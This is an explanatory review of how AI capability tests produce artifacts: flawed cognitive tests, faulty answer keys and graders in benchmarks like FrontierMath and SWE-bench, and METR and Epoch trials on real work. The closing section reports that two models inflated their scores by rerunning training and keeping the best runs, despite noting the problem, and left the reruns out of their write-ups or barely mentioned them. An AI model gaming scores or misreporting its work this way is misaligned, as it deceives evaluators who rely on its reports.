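A language model can use every word of its prompt while it answers, which is more like a person having the page in view than answering without rereading. The test without rereading is therefore not a fairer comparison, though Goldberg and colleagues consider it more natural for people. People who had the page in view beat both Falcon and GPT-4, so the original finding holds up reasonably well for those two models, though not for o1.

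The scoring was less sound. One item states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no, although a reader might well assume that someone kissed her back. Actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging, appeared in 40% of the items, and both people and some of the models did worse on these. When Goldberg's team reviewed the models' longer answers, they judged that the original researchers had marked 25% of them too harshly or incorrectly.

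### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string problems. In a problem of this kind, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet.

The models might have relied on familiar strings from their training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West responded with variations on the letter-string problems. GPT-3 failed these variations, but people still solved them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet. For example, if the alphabet runs G, T, B, K, R, W, D and GTB becomes GTR, then TBK becomes TBW, because the last letter again moves two places. Millière and Rathkopf recount that the models did worse on such problems, and that Lewis and Mitchell took this as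 evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to count positions, and that language models counted badly. When they let a model count by writing and running code, it solved the problems. On this account, the model had understood the analogy but miscounted and gave the wrong letter.

Both people and models have to count, but people can look back at the printed alphabet and move along it one letter at a time. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that this makes counting easier for people than for models.

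The evidence from code is fairly good, because even when a program counts positions for the model, the model still has to find the rule that turns GTB into GTR. Whether counting is only an auxiliary demand depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers should remove the counting if they want to know whether a model can recognize a relation, but they may regard finding the right letter as part of the task if they want to know whether it can apply the relation in an unfamiliar setting.

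Neither side's result settles whether the models relied on familiar strings to solve the ordinary problems. The dispute was about GPT-3 and GPT-4, which answered without the long written reasoning that current models produce.

### A negative finding that its authors tested

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a range of tests that require working out what someone else knows or believes. GPT-4 did well on most of them but poorly on stories about a faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without knowing a key fact. Someone might criticize a pair of curtains, unaware that the listener has just bought them. The researchers looked for an artifact in this result before anyone else did.

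In the test, subjects read a story in which a speaker makes a hurtful remark, and they must judge whether the speaker knew it was hurtful. GPT-4 could recognize that the remark was hurtful, but it tended to reply that the story did not give enough information to say whether the speaker knew. It may have failed to work out what the speaker knew, or it may have worked this out but not committed to an answer that the story did not state.

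Strachan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was failing to make the inference or was reluctant to commit to it by asking whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered correctly, which points to reluctance.

The team also checked a result in which a model had done well. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original stories, where the right answer is always that the speaker did not know. When the team wrote new versions in which the speaker probably did know, Llama 2's advantage disappeared. The model had apparently tended to answer that the speaker did not know, whatever the story suggested, and the original scores had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

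### The Stroop test

In the Stroop test, which dates from the 1930s, a person sees color words in colored ink and has to name the ink color. This is harder when the word and the ink conflict, as when the word BLUE appears in red, because reading is automatic. Psychologists use the test to measure executive control, the ability to follow a goal and suppress an automatic response.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. Each model received an image of a list of words. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, when the words conflicted with their ink colors, GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude's accuracy was stable up to twenty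 words, then fell to 24% at forty. People stay at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives different figures for forty-word lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. These probably come from lists that mixed matching and conflicting words. According to the press release, accuracy on the conflicting words in those lists fell close to zero.

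The models read the words almost perfectly, and they named the colors almost perfectly when the list contained strings of X's instead of words. Trouble seeing the colors or working through a list therefore cannot explain the fall in accuracy on longer lists. Small errors adding up over a long answer, as in Tower of Hanoi, cannot explain it either, because the researchers scored each word separately. A constant error rate would have given the same percentage correct at every length.

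The models' early mistakes may have led to more mistakes. A person in a Stroop experiment usually responds to one word at a time, but the models wrote out a whole list. Once a model has mistakenly read a few words instead of naming their colors, its answer contains examples of the wrong task, and Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Showing a model the same forty words in forty separate images would test this explanation.

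Critics on Reddit mostly objected to the age of the models. This was fair, because Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had posted the main findings with their *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025, about a year and a half before the journal article. TechRadar notes that the paper also contains a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from September 2025. These models did only slightly better than the older ones, but GPT-5 made no mistakes when its reasoning mode wrote and ran code. All three are now well behind the leading models, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

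No direct replication appears to have come out by early December 2026, but three other studies bear on the result. The closest is *CogBattery* (2026), which compared models with people on text versions of several psychological tests. The models' accuracy on Stroop items fell from 92.6% when word and color matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. So more than one research team has found that models have trouble with conflicting words, and the trouble occurs in text as well as images.

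The same study gives reasons to doubt that the models' disadvantage is built into transformers. The disadvantage was much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only four of them showed it. On another test of executive control, which requires holding back a response, none of the nine responded when they should not have, while people did so 21% of the time.

Prompt wording also affects results. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked six models, "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the color of the ink or the color the word names. Most did markedly worse when the two colors conflicted. One model, retested with two different prompts, showed the effect both times, but the size of the effect depended on how specific the prompt was.

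The third study used the flanker test, in which the subject responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters signaled the same response as the middle letter, but scored only 40% to 60% when they signaled the other one. With two possible responses, guessing would score about 50%. In the published version, de Langis et al. (2026) write that reasoning models often do not yet fully make up for such weaknesses but may in future.

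Together, these results suggest that many models are more easily distracted by conflicting information than people are. They do not establish what the press release calls "fundamental limitations." Patel was more cautious in the interview with Dolan, saying, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He said more training data would probably help with longer lists, but he expected it to produce a task-specific skill rather than general control.

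### When the demand is part of the ability

Patel does not count running code as passing the Stroop test. A strategy that avoids suppressing the urge to read "defeats the purpose of the Stroop task," he told Dolan, and people can cheat in the same way by blurring their vision. His objection is stronger than the usual complaint about tools, because the code removes the difficulty that the test measures. Without that difficulty, the test is like the lists of X's, which involve no conflict and which the models passed.

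If researchers remove every demand that a model finds hard, the test may no longer measure the ability in question. Hu and Frank distinguish the ability being tested from auxiliary demands, using the example of an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand. This distinction works well when researchers agree on what the ability includes, but it cannot settle the argument about shuffled alphabets, because they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability.

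Dentella and colleagues also worry that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have humanlike language. That would be true if critics only had to name a possible auxiliary demand, but researchers can test whether a particular demand caused a failure. Lampinen did this by adding examples, and Strachan and colleagues did it by rewording a question. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, two of the four models still did no better than chance.

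## Audits of answer keys and graders

Even a test with clear instructions, room for long answers and a fair comparison with people can count correct answers as failures if the answer key is wrong or the grader is faulty. Researchers find these errors by auditing the benchmark, which means rechecking its questions, answer key and grader. Audits in 2026 found far more errors in some well-known benchmarks than their builders had expected.

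### Why faulty items matter more for better models

Suppose a test has 100 items, and 20 of them reject correct answers. A model that can solve 90% of both the sound and the faulty items gets 72 of the 80 sound ones right. It also solves 18 of the faulty ones, but the test records these as failures, so 18 of the model's 28 recorded failures are false. For a model that can solve only 30% of each kind, 6 of the 76 recorded failures are false.

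| Items the model can solve | Recorded score | Recorded failures | False failures | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| 60% | 48% | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| 90% | 72% | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| 100% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

If a model can solve a share *a* of the items and a share *f* of the items are faulty, its recorded score is *a*(1 − *f*), and false failures, which are correct answers marked wrong, make up *af* of the test. When 20% of the items are faulty, fewer than one in ten failures by a model that can solve 30% of the items would be false, so someone who read ten of them might well decide that the test was sound. For a model that can solve 90%, about six in ten failures would be false. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48.

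The calculation assumes that faulty items are as hard as the others and that nobody can pass a faulty item. Both assumptions can fail in real benchmarks, because errors may be more common in difficult questions and a model can pass a faulty item if it has memorized the stored answer.

### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, tested six leading models that could run code and had plenty of time to think. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models scored over 90% on older mathematics benchmarks.

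The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A pass was therefore good evidence that a model had solved the problem, but a failure was weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the problem or its stored answer might be wrong. An expert had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

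Epoch later divided the problems into Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which is research mathematics. By October 2025, the best score on a single run through the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts.

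Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 percentage points between one run and two to 1.5 between 16 and 32. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch allowed 7 more points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and about 6 for the other models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It set aside 10% of the benchmark for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. The 10% was meant to be cautious, since Epoch had originally estimated an error rate of 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

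Epoch also picked ten problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times, but it failed every time. If a problem is sound, 132 failures in a row would mean that the true success rate is probably below about 2%. The failures would not be evidence of a low success rate if the stored answer were wrong, because a correct solution would be marked wrong too.

### The 2026 revision

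Epoch AI began by fixing two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other was worded incorrectly, and Epoch gave the corrected problem only to models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, so weaker models could not gain from the fix. Epoch also found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as written, although its author had meant to ask something else.

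According to the same changelog, network or server errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, and the grader generally counted those problems as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers checked the problems, Epoch released version 2 on June 12. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of changes.

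| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Bad luck in the early sampling probably doesn't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems had been faulty from the start, a random sample of 20 would have contained at most one faulty problem only about 3 times in 10,000. Either the early reviewers missed many errors, or the problems Epoch added later had more of them. Random sampling prevents auditors from picking unusual items, but their estimate will still be too low if they miss errors.

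Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that every model's score rose after the revision, while the rankings stayed similar. Before the revision, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists the model at 82.5% on the new Tiers 1–3. If the 50% figure also covers those tiers, the faulty-item formula fits well. A model that can solve 82.5% of the problems would score about 47% on a test where 43% of the items reject correct answers.

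GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 roughly doubled, from about 35% to the "about 75 percent" reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections can't explain the whole increase. The scores correspond to about 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version and 31 of the 41 in the new one, a gain of 14. Epoch had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so at least two of the new successes must have been on problems it hadn't changed. Different settings or ordinary variation between runs could account for those.

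### What remains of the earlier claims

The 2024 headline is still accurate for the models Epoch tested. The faults hid few correct answers because the models could solve few of the problems. Even if correct answers were rejected on 42% of the problems, a model with a recorded score of 2% could really solve only about 3.4%.

The 2025 extrapolation does not hold up. The models had left 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unsolved, and the audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in those tiers. These may not be the same problems, since a model can sometimes give the intended answer to a badly worded question. But the overlap could be large enough that the models had failed on few or no sound problems that were beyond their ability. Running GPT-5 many times on version 2 would settle this, but newer models' high scores can't, because the claim was about the models of October 2025.

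In June 2026, Epoch ranked Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. By mid-September, GPT-6 Astra held the record on the combined mathematics index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, so the model missed about one problem.

Such a high score is also evidence that the answer key is correct, because when a model reaches the stored answer to a problem that is nearly impossible to guess, that answer is probably right. However, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, including 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed no sign of relying on that access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight of the problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had kept from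 OpenAI.

Epoch's next benchmark has no stored answers that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026, all written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model has to prove or disprove each statement. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still change the problem.

### Tests that reject working code

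For programming benchmarks, the grader is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model is given the description and the code, writes a change, and succeeds if the modified program passes tests that the model was not shown. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers to exclude unfair ones.

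The review did not catch every flaw. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description did not. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation," which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

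The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit provides no estimate for the 362 problems it left out. Even so, 82 is large compared with the number of problems the best models failed to solve. The top score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 problems unsolved.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only," and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Flawed tests can therefore fail a model that writes a good fix and pass one that remembers the original. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

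It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

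Some tasks counted as broken because their tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix, rather than because they would fail a correct one. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. The best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because it scored 80.3% and only 70% of the tasks were not broken. It could have passed them through weak tests, memory or a good guess about what the tests required.

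CORE-Bench's grader was too strict about numbers. The team that built the benchmark had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, to allow for small differences between runs. But some papers gave exactly the same result all three times, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, so the interval had no width and the grader rejected an answer that differed only in a distant decimal place. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives a simpler example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00." Graders can also misread which answer a model chose. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that the rule for handling unreadable answers could change accuracy by up to 22 points.

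After the regrading, Claude Opus 4.5 had only two failures left on CORE-Bench, and both appeared to be real. The team had checked that model's answers by hand, so its 95% score is not directly comparable with the scores other models got from the automatic grader. A second set of papers offered a fairer test. The researchers had set it aside when they built the benchmark, to be used once an agent passed 80%, and they now planned to use it.

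### Disputed answers in multiple-choice and expert exams

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by finding questions where models disagreed with the answer key. They gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong on 63 of them and that the other six remained unresolved.

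One question was about what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase raises consumer spending and lowers net exports by the same amount.

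The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

The 69 questions were the ones most likely to have bad keys, so their error rate does not represent MMLU as a whole. The 63 errors are only 1.2% of the questions that Yue and Vance tested. An earlier review by human experts had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. Yue and Vance's search for unanimous disagreement would have missed 51 of those errors, because all 12 models opposed the original key in only 34 cases. The 85 errors and the 29 new ones that Yue and Vance found make 114 known errors, or 2.1% of the questions.

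The answers in Humanity's Last Exam are hard to check because its 2,500 questions, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts, are often so specialized that few other people can verify them. In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published papers and reported that many conflicted with the evidence. Such a conflict is a good reason to recheck a question, but it does not prove that the exam's answer is wrong, since published papers can be mistaken and some questions depend on a narrow reading of the wording.

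A later project verified and repaired questions across the exam. Eight leading models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong. The gain on those items shows that the original exam had substantially understated the models' ability. But it was well short of 100 points, so the models still got many of the repaired questions wrong.

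### The bias of checking only failures

Most of these audits began with items that models had failed. This is an efficient way to find correct answers that a wrong key or strict grader marked as failures, but it can only raise scores. Suppose that a model really completes 80 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly rejects five good answers and wrongly accepts five bad ones, so the recorded score of 80% happens to be correct. An auditor who reviews only the 20 recorded failures will find the five good answers and raise the score to 85%. The five false passes remain, so the corrected score is less accurate than the original.

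*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the answer key. It found that two of the 25 multiple-choice answers in the key to a high school exam were wrong. This review would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave, and models trained on a leaked exam could repeat its mistakes.

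The CORE-Bench team recommends manually checking the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark, where grading bugs are common. These checks can show whether the remaining failures are real, but they don't ensure an accurate score because they miss tasks wrongly marked as passed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent passed 38% of airline service tasks by doing nothing.

A better design includes items that the models passed. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, audited 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all 12 had solved. The researchers mixed the three groups together and did not tell the auditor which group each question came from. Even a sample of 60 is useful, because if an auditor finds no faults in it, probably no more than about 5% of the questions that every model solved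 have faulty keys.

The same audit upheld flags on 125 questions. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, and the only change in the ranking was that two closely matched DeepSeek models swapped places. As with FrontierMath, the faults affected the scores more than the ranking.

### Models as judges of the answer key

*From Small to Large* used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, as its auditor. The researchers' precautions included hiding the other models' answers and having the auditor choose its own answer before rating the key. There were 94 questions that no model had solved but on which at least eight of the 12 had agreed on the same answer. Of these, 59 remained flagged by the auditor, and on 45 its own answer matched the one the models had agreed on. These matches could mean that the key was wrong, or that Claude made the same mistakes as the other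 models. The researchers released the flagged questions so that doctors could review them.

Models share mistakes. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three AI graders on about 1,000 answers, and each grader made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 15% to 17% of them. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on the same answer about four times, but this happened 89 times. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent judges.

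In tests of what AI cannot do, a failure that many models share looks like an error in the answer key. On the problem about Oliver's kiwis, for example, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both answered 185 instead of 190. An auditor who trusted the models' agreement would have changed the key to 185 and marked their wrong answers as correct. Yue and Vance avoided this mistake by using the models only to select questions and having people decide whether the key was wrong.

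Automated checks can also raise false alarms. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a program to search for exam questions that had appeared in more than one year with different official answers. The program flagged 27 sets, but a manual check found only two real conflicts. In 14 sets, the questions had the same text but referred to different pictures, which the program could not process. Another nine differed only in spacing or punctuation.

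A model's judgment is easier to test when it grades answers than when it decides what the answer key should be. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to mathematics questions and compared its decisions with fixed rules on 70,431 answers where the rules could be applied. The two agreed 99.31% of the time, and GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 cases and stricter in 132. The paper concludes that the grader had no systematic bias. It did lean towards leniency, but not enough to affect the scores much. The check covered passes as well as failures, so it could find errors in both directions.

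Some auditors find likely errors by looking for suspicious patterns in models' answers instead of asking a model to review the questions. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may well have a wrong key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the method on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which measures how well models can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. JudgeBench took some of its questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and copied wrong keys along with them. On one calculus problem, a model that chose the correct answer, 209.1 meters, would have been marked wrong.

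## Trials on real work in software and research

An auditor can usually determine whether an exam answer is right, but most paid work has no answer key. People judge whether a program or a research paper is good enough, and the result also depends on who uses the AI system, with what tools and for how long. Any of these factors can cause a failure that has little to do with the system's abilities.

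### Experienced programmers in early 2025

In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

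Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. At the measured rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 80. Experts were even further off, with economics experts predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

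A later post, METR (2026), gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the large speedups that people had predicted for these developers and tools, but it doesn't show that the developers lost much time. The estimate also depends on a statistical adjustment. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder to begin with. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

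The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, since they could choose not to use the tools whenever they expected no benefit. Developers who judged this well would not be slowed down by having the option, unless they were happy to work more slowly for less effort. The slowdown therefore partly reflects the developers' judgment, and Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among its likely causes.

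The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including several experimental artifacts, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for ten. An unfamiliar editor did not explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. It remained unclear whether heavy users of AI had declined to take part, and whether better prompts or more computing time would have produced better code.

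The other four likely causes were the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and age of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects, and that later models might do so on the projects in the study.

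METR also gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone. METR (2025) reports that the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. According to Becker and colleagues, agents often got the core function right but left out documentation, tests or the project's required style. A benchmark that relied on the automated tests would have counted much of this work as finished.

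### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a more varied group of projects. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was available | +19% | −18% | −4% |
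| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish a speedup. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, because the two estimates are roughly 2.3 standard errors apart if treated as independent. However, six of the original developers did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

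METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

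Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by 15%. If the developer leaves the three on which AI helps out of the trial, it will show no saving, even if the remaining tasks are fairly assigned at random and every measurement is correct.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

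METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its author chose assumptions that favored high speedups to see how much the tasks and people missing from the data could matter.

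METR has since tried a design in which everyone works with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the problem of held-back tasks, but it does not measure how either model compares with working without AI.

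Evidence from inside an AI company is more current but harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR published the data from both developer trials, so outsiders could reanalyze them.

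### Artifacts and outdated results

Some reported failures are artifacts of a flawed test, and these misrepresented the system from the start. Others were right about the systems tested but are outdated because newer systems succeed. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the test and the system separately. If the old system passes once researchers repair the test, the failure was an artifact. If it still fails a sound test that a newer system passes, the result is outdated.

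Eight of Claude Opus 4.5's answers on CORE-Bench were wrongly marked as failures and passed when regraded. Those failures were artifacts of the grading, and an artifact calls for a correction to the original paper. GPT-3.5's failure at planning problems is instead outdated, because GPT-5 rivals specialized planning programs. An outdated result only needs to be kept with its date and the names of the models.

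METR's finding of a 19% slowdown looks outdated. Becker and colleagues found no artifact that explained it, and later estimates suggest a speedup. But nobody can properly run either of the two checks on a trial with people. Developers cannot return to their habits of early 2025, and many will no longer work without AI. Their skill with the tools has changed along with the tools themselves, so a speedup now would not show which change caused it.

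Task selection may have skewed the first trial too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown was accurate for the tasks in the trial but too pessimistic about the developers' work as a whole. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

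### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found. The human method, called SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Usually, a model learning to write code gets a single score for each attempt, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to work out which parts of the attempt to change.

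*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train models. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that did not count. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

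The gains that did not count came from rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the best results. Both models did this, although they had noted in their written reasoning that it would inflate their scores. Training runs vary by chance, so the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch found the reruns by reading the transcripts.

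Most of Epoch's precautions guarded against false success. The best check against false failure was an extra experiment in which Fable 5 received the text of the SDPO paper. It still did not match the paper's score, so a lack of ideas cannot be the only reason for the shortfall. But a fault in the set-up that kept anyone from reaching that score would produce the same result. The comparison therefore depends on evidence that SDPO itself reaches the score with the same starting code and computing time.

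Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch tested the model with those limits in place, the model's failure may be weak evidence of what it could do without them.

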